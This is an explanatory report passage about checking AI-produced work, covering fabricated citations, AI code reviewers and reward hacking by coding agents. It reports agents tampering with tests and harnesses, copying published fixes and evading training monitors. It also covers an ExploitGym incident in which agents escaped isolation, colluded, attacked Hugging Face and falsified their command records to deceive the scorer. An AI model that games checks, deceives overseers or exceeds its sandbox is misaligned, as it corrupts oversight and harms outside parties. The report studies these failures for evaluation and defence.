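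Comparing citations from several models may help detect fabricated ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that 16.5% were accurate overall, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models produced independently. But models are more likely to agree on famous papers, so keeping only the citations that three models share would probably discard many real but obscure ones.

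None of these tools establishes whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it.

### Working links and unsupported sentences

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web over many steps and write a report with references. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models search tools and 130 research questions. A program split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with the pages it cited. The first test was whether the link worked. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the specific facts.

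For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were relevant. The pages supported the claims they were cited for much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who opens a link and skims the page will therefore usually be satisfied, even though the page often doesn't contain the claim. These reports would have scored nearly full marks on the charity's count of working links.

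Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. More searching made support worse.

| Maximum tool calls | Supported, GPT-5.4 | Supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, but at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of which source contained which fact as they collect more.

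Part of the fall may come from how the study measures support. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage without its own citation. If deeper searching leads to longer passages between citations, more sentences will fail even if the model's claims are no less well supported. The judge also counts uncertain cases as unsupported, and Onweller and colleagues calibrated it on only 50 to 100 of its judgements. A sentence counted as unsupported may still be true, since the evidence may be in a source that the report cites elsewhere or doesn't cite.

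*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by tracing errors inside three open-source systems. In such systems, some agents search, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. An AI judge compares each sentence an agent writes with the inputs that agent received. The sentence may contain something that no input supports, rely on an input that had no citation, drop its citation, or cite only some of the sources it needs.

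In a system called AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation faults. So when a citation in such a report fails, supporting evidence may still exist, because it was often lost while the system was producing the report.

Errors were rarest when an agent summarised one document at a time. Such summaries in the system MS-Agent had faults in 0.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 62.0% when AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a query together. This fits the idea that models lose track of sources when they combine them, although the systems also differ in other ways, including the models they use. The judge agreed with human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences mean little. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it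 source excerpts instead of notes raised the share of fully supported claims by about 5%.

### Gaming or error

All of these citations passed a check or probably would have, but they count as gaming only if they were included because of the score or requirement.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that none of the 3,030 responses to questions that didn't request references contained a formal citation, so all the fabrication followed a request to cite. This is consistent with gaming, because the model supplies citations in the requested form without real sources behind them. It is equally consistent with inability, because a model that has to recall references from memory will get many wrong, and those errors can appear only when it writes references.

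Other fabricated citations are copied from existing sources. Ansari found that one of the NeurIPS citations had already appeared in an early version of an unrelated paper, whose authors later corrected it. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors also take references from Google Scholar and reference managers, which contain errors too. Someone who copies a false reference in good faith is careless, regardless of who invented it.

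Whether a fabricated citation counts as gaming may also differ between the model and the person who submits its work. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills, deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI as possible causes. A paper mill, which produces manuscripts for people who need publications, is gaming the journal's checks, but a student who trusts a chatbot is not, even if both submit the same invented reference.

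A researcher trying to settle the question for a model would first need to know where the reference came from. Rao and colleagues found no archived copies of any of the dead links from four OpenAI models, which suggests that the models had made up the addresses. Many of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent pointed to pages that had once existed, so the agent had probably retrieved those links.

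The next step would be to test whether fabrications become rarer when a model can answer "no source found" without penalty, or when its training never rewarded references. None of these studies did that. Their counts show how much bad work gets past the usual checks, but not how much of it is gaming.

### Experts who had already studied the question

Only the first two or three checks concern references. To judge whether conclusions follow and what is missing, Kirgis and colleagues used reviewers who had spent months on the same problem. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, computing power for experiments and web access. The papers' findings weren't public, so the agents couldn't look them up. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed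 the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The reviewers found the choices of data and experiments unprincipled and wrote that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. Checking the references would not have revealed this.

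Each agent also had to send drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Adding a caveat takes far less work than running a new experiment and makes a sentence easier to defend, but it doesn't make the research any stronger.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

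Ordinary peer review avoids some of these biases but is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones, so a single acceptance is weak evidence of the system's ability.

Each review took the experts days, so the study covers only two papers. The total effort was greater, because the experts could do the reviews only after spending months on the question themselves. A client usually commissions a report because nobody has answered the question yet, and in that case no such reviewer exists.

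### Linking each claim to its evidence

Checking a research report takes effort partly because the checker has to find the evidence before judging it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that tracing a report's claims to their sources takes more effort than reading the report. They describe an AI system that claimed to have improved training efficiency when its own experiment had used 23% more computation. Evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to establish what had happened.

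They propose that research agents keep a record that connects each claim to the passages and reasoning behind it. Four measures would then show how easy a report is to audit:

- Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way to a source.
- Soundness is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
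- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

The charity could answer the second of its five questions in much less time if every reference came with the exact passage. If each passage took two minutes to compare with its sentence, the charity could check all sixty references in two hours, while reading just ten of the sources in full takes five hours. It would no longer have to rely on a sample that can easily miss a single false reference.

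A passage can still mislead out of context. In a trial report, the researchers might explain in the next sentence that the rise in attendance disappeared once they allowed for illness. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of the excerpts in one system and 6.4% in another had lost context they needed. Rewarding a system for convincing passages could also lead it to choose them selectively, so the charity should still read a few sources in full.

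The links help much less in checking whether a report chose its evidence fairly or left something out. Rasheed and colleagues define contradictions as conflicts between sources that the system retrieved. A system could therefore score perfectly on all four measures even if it never retrieved the four trials that found no effect, or searched only for favourable evidence.

Rasheed and colleagues' standard for an auditable system is also awkward, because it requires verification to take much less effort than generation. An agent can write a report in minutes, and no careful check is that quick. It would make more sense to compare how long a check takes with and without the links. Rasheed and colleagues only offer a proposal and haven't measured how much time the links save.

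A client would also have to insist on such records, because few developers publish even simpler ones. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

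## Records of what an agent did

An execution trace lets a client check how an agent produced its work, which the finished work may not show. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in an open-source program. The agent searches the web, finds the maintainers' published fix, and copies it. Because the patch is the maintainers' own, it passes every test, including the held-out ones, and only the trace shows that the agent copied it.

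If the company just wanted the bug fixed, this is good work, and a human engineer might well have done the same. But it is gaming if the task was a test or a training exercise, because the check was then meant to show whether the agent can find and fix bugs itself. Whoever reads the trajectory has to know which the company wanted.

### Seven suspect behaviours

The Qwen Team looked for such shortcuts in the trajectories of one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, on coding tasks built from real changes on GitHub. As *The Verification Horizon* explains, the tests for these tasks check only the final state of the code. The team had already closed some loopholes by deleting later changes from each project's history, since they could reveal the fix, and by cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then looked for seven behaviours in the trajectories. Overall, 59.99% of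 runs were "resolved", meaning that they passed the tests.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of runs | Resolved rate (points from 59.99%) | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution retrieval | Fetches or applies the published fix | 4.32% | 72.34% (+12.35) | +0.054 |
| External lookup | Searches outside sources for details of the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% (+1.70) | +0.010 |
| History mining | Searches the project's local history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% (−3.44) | −0.036 |
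| Evaluator-aware patching | Shapes the patch around how the grader might work | 8.78% | 56.39% (−3.60) | −0.023 |
| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code that suits the particular tests it can see | 30.00% | 51.62% (−8.37) | −0.112 |
| Test tampering | Changes the tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% (−12.70) | −0.051 |
| Harness tampering | Changes the test settings or the environment | 8.25% | 41.47% (−18.52) | −0.113 |

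The team groups the last five behaviours as leaks in the environment it supplied. Solution retrieval and external lookup depend on the agent looking for an answer, so hardening the environment can't fully prevent them. A run can show several behaviours, so the shares can't be added together.

All seven correlations are weak, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no association. The strongest explains only about 1% of the variation in success. Only the two behaviours that involve looking elsewhere for the answer correlate with more success. The team concludes that hardening has removed much of the advantage of the other five. That is plausible for history mining, because the deleted changes would have contained the fix. But the team gives no figures from before the hardening, so the table can't confirm this conclusion.

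The table also can't show that a behaviour caused a run to pass or fail. An agent may change the test settings only when it is stuck, in which case the difficulty of the tasks explains the low success rate. Published fixes may be easier to find for popular projects, whose bugs may also be easier to repair. Comparing runs on the same task, with and without the behaviour, would help separate these explanations.

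A behaviour can be negatively correlated with passing and still be common among the runs that pass. Multiplying each behaviour's share of runs by its resolved rate shows that about 15.5% of all runs overfitted to visible tests and passed, while 3.1% retrieved a solution and passed. These are about a quarter and a twentieth of all passing runs, respectively. Retrieval may still be the greater worry in training, because runs that use it pass more often.

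Many of the flagged runs may not involve gaming. The team's example of test tampering is an agent that added a new test file to reproduce a bug, which is ordinary practice, although the agent had been told not to modify the tests. In the example of harness tampering, the agent considers skipping a test on software versions that lack the relevant feature, which the team notes can be legitimate. The evidence for history mining includes a command that developers routinely use to view past changes. So the 21% and 30% are better read as shares of runs worth checking.

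The solution retrieval example is much clearer. The agent worked out which change had fixed the issue and requested its contents. The team had confirmed that the published fix passes the tests, but about 28% of the runs in this class failed them, so some agents must have failed to get the fix or to apply it properly.

### Penalising the route

The team then added a monitor to the training of another version of Qwen-Turbo. The monitor records the agent's commands, network requests, file edits and final patch, and compares them with a set of suspicious patterns, such as opening the page of the original fix. A match lowers the reward. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of trajectories, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and looks for new shortcuts. If a shortcut keeps appearing, the team adds a pattern for it.

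A run is "hacked" if it triggers the monitor, whether or not it passes. A passing run is "hacked resolved" if it triggers the monitor and "clean resolved" if it doesn't. The team tested the model on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, one covering more programming languages and one with longer tasks. Each cell gives the rate without monitoring and then with it, and the last column adds the clean and hacked resolved rates.

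| Benchmark | Hacked | Hacked resolved | Clean resolved | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.49% → 2.13% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 31.19% → 1.59% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.60% → 0.20% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 37.76% → 1.31% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

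Over 40% of the unmonitored model's passes came from runs whose trajectories showed a suspected shortcut. Someone who saw only the test results would have missed this and concluded that monitoring made the model worse, because the total pass rate fell by almost 8 points.

The 20-point rise in clean passes doesn't mean the model became that much better at fixing bugs. Suppose the unmonitored model looks up a fix for a bug it could have repaired itself. The clean rate counts that run as a failure. If monitoring stops the model from looking up the fix, it repairs the bug itself and the run counts as a success, although the model's ability hasn't changed.

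Among the runs that didn't trigger the monitor, about 65% passed without monitoring and 61% with it. The clean rate therefore rose because far more runs were clean, not because clean runs passed more often. The lower pass rate doesn't show a loss of ability, because the unmonitored model may have taken shortcuts mainly on the hardest tasks, which would leave easier ones among its clean runs.

The training curves are stronger evidence that selection on test results favoured shortcuts. Without the monitor, the clean rate dropped sharply late in training, while the pass rate could stay high. Zhang saw no such growth in shortcuts on short Python exercises, but searching for a published fix can work on many tasks, unlike the errors in those exercises.

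### Who decides that a run is hacked

In these results, a run counts as hacked if the monitor flags it, and the same monitor was used to lower the reward in training. The fall in hacked runs from 37.76% to 1.31% therefore shows that the model mostly stopped doing what the monitor detects. It may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may have switched to ones the monitor misses.

Updating the patterns reduces this risk, especially because the reviewer also reads passing runs that the monitor didn't flag. But the reviewer is itself a model and can miss shortcuts, and one that appears only occasionally may never be added to the patterns. The Qwen Team reports precision and recall against human labels for its AI judge of task quality, but not for the monitor.

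Some shortcuts leave little or nothing to detect. If the published fix was in a model's training data, the model can write it from memory without running any suspicious commands. A model can also fit code to the visible tests through ordinary edits.

False alarms would distort the results in the other direction. If the monitor flags an agent that had an innocent reason to look through a project's history, the unmonitored model's measured clean rate is too low. Training against such flags could also discourage sensible working habits.

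To find out how much gaming remains, people could read a random sample of the passing runs that the monitor cleared, or plant shortcuts, as Roth and colleagues did. The team could also test both models with the network cut off, so that neither could look up a fix online. *The Verification Horizon* reports such a comparison for a different training method, but not for the monitor.

### Too much to read

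A program can quickly search records for known patterns, but working out what happened in an unfamiliar incident can take an enormous amount of reading. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

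Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed through the specified flaw, and that these agents worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack grew out of this effort, mainly because the agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

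The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each one. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

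They therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. The model searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated passages, along with some random ones, and wrote a summary.

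The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but for some of the twelve searches they didn't have time to read much of it.

### What the investigators sampled

The investigators first had to check whether they had the right transcripts. They started with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of messages and tried to find each author in the transcripts. For 15 messages about the attack, they found only 3 of the authors. OpenAI later found 6, and estimated from a larger sample that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

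OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and the investigators repeated the test with 100 random messages. The analysis agents found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and identified a likely author for 6 more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in this set wrote well over 95% of the messages, although the transcripts have gaps and cover only a bit over 90% of the activity.

A sample of this kind is useful for estimating coverage but likely to miss rare behaviour. The full search found only three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents alerted one. If each example was in a different transcript, a random sample of 30 transcripts would have had a 7% to 13% chance of including any of them.

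Although the model searched every transcript, an early search for deception missed cases where agents had falsified the record of their own commands. After finding some in follow-up work, the investigators added a search specifically for tampering. This led them to 96 transcripts with falsified commands, about 7% of the total, but still missed at least one case they knew about.

The results also depended on how the investigators phrased the question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Under looser definitions, some of which included other ways of interfering with the scorer, the figure was about 50%.

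### What they could not establish

Wijk and colleagues expect that the analysis contains errors they didn't catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent had disguised a malicious change as routine work, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

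About 5% of the agents in the incident were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The investigators didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, though people couldn't have covered the same material in six days.

All the falsified commands they found were small, obvious tests. They can't rule out subtler ones, since a successful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript. They don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

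The scope that the investigators agreed with OpenAI left out other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators say that the text notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

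### When agents expect someone to read the record

The agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without breaking into the programs, which would have been enough to pass a check on the answers alone. But they falsified commands because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

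The agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to mislead the scorer, so this was strategic deception as well as gaming, and more than a reinforced habit. Checking the record can therefore give agents a reason to tamper with it, just as checking the result gives them a reason to tamper with tests.

Where the record is stored matters. Some agents edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate system had recorded those. Falsified commands are harder to guard against, because even a separate system can accurately record a command that never ran.

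### Checking the route or the result

Reading an agent's whole trajectory usually takes far more work than testing the result. In ExploitGym, the answer is a short piece of data that a program can compare with the correct one almost instantly, but analyzing each transcript used about $300 of computing. A 17-line patch may take minutes to test and read, while the record of how the agent wrote it can include hundreds of commands and false starts.

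A narrow question, though, can be quicker to answer from the record. For example, a program could use the agent's log to list in seconds which of the breakfast report's sixty sources the agent never opened. That wouldn't show whether the other sources support the report's claims, but the charity would know which references to distrust first.

The better choice also depends on the kind of gaming.

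| What the agent did | Check of the finished work | Check of the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Copied a published fix | Finds nothing wrong, because the patch is correct | Shows the search and the download |
| Ran an experiment ten times and reported the best result | Sees one good result | Shows all ten runs |
| Wrote code that works only for the visible tests | Held-out tests can expose it | May show only ordinary edits |
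| Weakened a test | A fresh copy of the original test can expose it | Shows the edit |
| Wrote a fix from memory | Finds nothing wrong | Shows no search |
| Falsified the output of a command | Running the work again on a clean machine can expose it | May show a convincing but false record |

The Qwen Team found visible-test overfitting in 30% of runs. Held-out tests would usually be a better check for this than reading the trajectories, because they take little time to run and nobody has to guess why the agent wrote a particular line. Held-out tests can't detect solution retrieval, because a correct patch passes them even if the agent copied it.

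Neither kind of check catches a fix written from memory. To rule that out, the tester needs a bug whose fix didn't exist when the model was trained.

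## AI reviewers as a cheaper check

METR's investigators could not have read 1,300 agent transcripts in six days, so they had an AI model read them. If AI can review other AI work that quickly, premise 4 may be wrong, because clients would have an affordable way to check what their partial checks leave out.

An AI reviewer doesn't have to redo the work, because one confirmed fault is reason enough to send it back. The reviewer is also fast enough to look for faults in all of the work instead of a sample. AI reviewers should improve along with the models that produce the work, since a better model can do both jobs.

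Suppose an AI reviewer reads all sixty of the breakfast report's sources and flags each false reference 70% of the time. If three references are false and the reviewer's misses are independent, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of flagging at least one. A person who opens ten references has a 43% chance of finding one. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of the sound references, it raises about three false alarms and two correct warnings. The charity then opens about five sources instead of ten and is far more likely to find a false one.

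So even a mediocre reviewer could help a lot, but a poor one that recognised only 10% of false references would flag at least one of the three only 27% of the time.

### From CriticGPT to a reviewer that runs the code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on a score that predicted their ratings.

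CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked from its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

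*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier reviewer, CriticGPT, suited simpler tasks and wasn't fit for practical use. CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. The newer reviewer, part of OpenAI's coding system Codex, can read the whole codebase and run the code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

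### When a warning is worth raising

A reviewer that reports every suspicion will catch the most faults, but people may stop reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_verification is the human cost of verifying the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage a wrong one does.

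Suppose a fault would waste five hours later on, a comment takes half an hour to verify, and a false alarm wastes another half an hour. The comment is worth making if it is more than 18% likely to be right. If the fault would waste only one hour, the comment has to be more than 67% likely to be right. If verifying the comment also takes a full hour, it isn't worth making, however likely it is to be right.

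Checking a single review comment can take an hour. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalls thinking that a comment on her own code was wrong, then discovering after an hour's work that it was right. She adds that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. AI review therefore reduces the work of finding a suspected fault, but a person may still need a long time to confirm it.

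OpenAI accepted modestly lower recall in exchange for higher precision. That tradeoff is sensible for a tool that developers can ignore, but less suitable for detecting gaming. Confirming a suspicion of gaming can be slow because someone first has to establish what the client wanted. A client worried about gaming could accept false alarms and instruct the reviewer to share as many findings as possible. OpenAI also prefers false alarms to missed errors in the checks it uses in training.

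In use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. A code change follows 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The lower figure could mean that comments on Codex's code are wrong more often, or that people are less likely to act on comments about code they didn't write.

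Neither figure measures recall, because the 64% of pull requests without a comment could be sound or contain faults the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, but give no number. All of these figures are the developer's own.

### Faults that nobody has found

OpenAI also tested how much computation its reviewer needs. It collected faults in its own codebase that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then counted how many the current reviewer found with different token budgets. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens the producer had used. Larger budgets mostly improved the reviewer's confidence estimates and reduced false alarms.

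This is some evidence that finding a fault takes less computation than producing the work, a comparison that *The Verification Horizon* didn't measure. But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. A tight budget is therefore riskier for AI-written code, which people have the least time to read.

The experiment can't measure how many faults the reviewer misses overall. If a codebase has 100 faults and people know of 60, a reviewer that finds 54 of those 60 scores 90%. Its true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 40 it finds. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the test can't determine whether the reviewer is right when it reports something new.

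Known faults are also likely to be easier to spot, because somebody has already found them. McAleese and colleagues noticed that people typically spotted bugs caught in ordinary work more easily than inserted ones. Gamed work is especially likely to be missing from a set of known faults because it passes people's usual checks.

More searching doesn't necessarily find every fault. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, compared review tools on 50 pull requests with a list of 136 known faults. Each new pass through the same pull requests found real faults that earlier passes had missed, with no sign that these were running out. At least three tools raised each of 41 concerns that weren't on the list. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such lists make recall look too high and precision too low. Most of the team work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for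 companies whose tools it covers.

### Recall on bugs that escaped review

A fairer test includes bugs that human reviewers missed and people found later. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built one from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Half of its 1,000 tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the change was merged, and the other half contain one that people found after the merge and traced back to the change. The AI reviewer sees the project as it was at the time and isn't told that there is a bug.

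The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that people caught before merging and 64.2% of those they found later, counting only its first five comments. Across both groups, it caught 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier. This supports the claim that reviewers improve along with producers. An average Opus 5 review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes.

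Recall was 15 points lower on bugs that the human reviewers had missed than on the other group, so measured recall depends on which known faults are used. It may be lower still on bugs that nobody has found yet.

Recall also fell by up to 25.5% on two private repositories belonging to a large company, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes too, which are the hardest for people to read. Zhang and colleagues found the same with commercial tools, whose combined score for precision and recall was nearly 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 lines or more than on changes of up to 50, almost entirely because recall fell.

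A patch that passes the tests but is wrong is a closer match for gamed work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three models to review 90 AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. The researchers had classed 55 of the patches as wrong, using stronger tests and a recheck of the labels. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting, 47% at medium and 45% at high. At each setting, it rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches.

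A high-effort review cost 12 cents, so money was hardly the obstacle. Raising the effort from medium to high caught only one more wrong patch, though the study didn't test the model's higher settings. If 16.7% of incoming patches were wrong, this reviewer would reduce the share among accepted patches to 8.8%. That would be a useful improvement for a few cents, but the reviewer would still accept nearly half of the wrong patches.

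The true result may be better, because accepting some of the 55 wrong patches may have been right. A model that classified the failures judged that, for 32 of them, the original request didn't require what the stronger test checked. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check every change.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report much lower recall on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. They mostly tested older or smaller models, which either reviewed the change once or criticised and revised their own review. They also tested Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist, which found only 8.1% of the defects, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. The share of comments that developers like or act on, which OpenAI reports for its reviewer, is therefore weak evidence of how much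 the reviewer misses.

| Faults | AI reviewer | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs people caught before merging (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% |
| Bugs people found after merging (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| Wrong patches that pass the tests (Shen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% |
| Known defects (Pereira and colleagues) | GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | 34% |
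| Known defects (Pereira and colleagues) | Gemini Code Assist | 8% |

The rows use different faults and rules, so they can't be ranked against each other. None of them measures gaming directly, because most of these faults were probably honest mistakes.

A reviewer can't detect some faults without knowing what the client wanted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with one planted bug in each of five functions. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, Claude caught all of them every time. When spotting them required unwritten knowledge of the subject, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, Claude raised a concern about whether the input was sorted but judged the function correct.

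AI reviewers can still check material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, where the AI had found a problem that could invalidate the paper's core data. Another thought an AI's finding seemed correct but couldn't be certain without reading all the code. Findings about one paper were checked with Claude Code, another AI tool. The scientists had the same difficulty as Trębacz, because confirming a good comment can take as much expertise as making it.

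### More comments and more pull requests

The people who maintain the code have to confirm the comments. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied how that work changed after GitHub launched an AI reviewer in its Copilot tools in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers who adopted it with 1,902 who didn't, using monthly data on open-source Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026.

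The maintainers adopted the reviewer in different months. For each group of adopters, the study compared the change after adoption with the change over the same period among maintainers who hadn't adopted it yet. This removes lasting differences between maintainers and trends that affect everyone. But a maintainer may turn on the reviewer just as a project is getting busier, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

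After adoption, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Together, these imply roughly 25% more comments.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer adds to the maintenance burden. The extra pull requests support this, since a person still has to decide whether to merge each one. The extra comments are harder to interpret. Some increase was inevitable if the count includes Copilot's own comments. A comment that exposes a real fault is additional checking worth some of the maintainer's time, so only comments that find nothing useful are purely a burden. They measured neither the hours maintainers spent nor the faults that reached users, so the study can't show which kind of comment was more common.

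The effects also changed over time. Human-written pull requests jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept increasing. At any given moment, an open human-written pull request was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, while an open pull request from a bot was about 21% less likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, for example to update a program's dependencies, so the result is weak evidence about AI agents.

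### Should agents replace human inspection?

If people can't keep up with reviewing AI work, one response is to stop requiring them to review it. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) draws on existing evidence to argue that coding agents have made routine human review unnecessary. He would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which somebody must be legally accountable.

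He first claims that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing a consistent style and explaining each change to the team. His main evidence is that agents now resolve over 80% of the tasks on SWE-bench. However, that benchmark scores whether patches pass tests, and the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. It also measures writing code rather than reviewing it, and direct measurements of review show that agents miss a substantial number of problems. Yang and colleagues found that agents were relatively better at catching severe bugs, while people were relatively better at catching code that would be hard to maintain. An agent's explanations also don't inform the team if nobody reads them.

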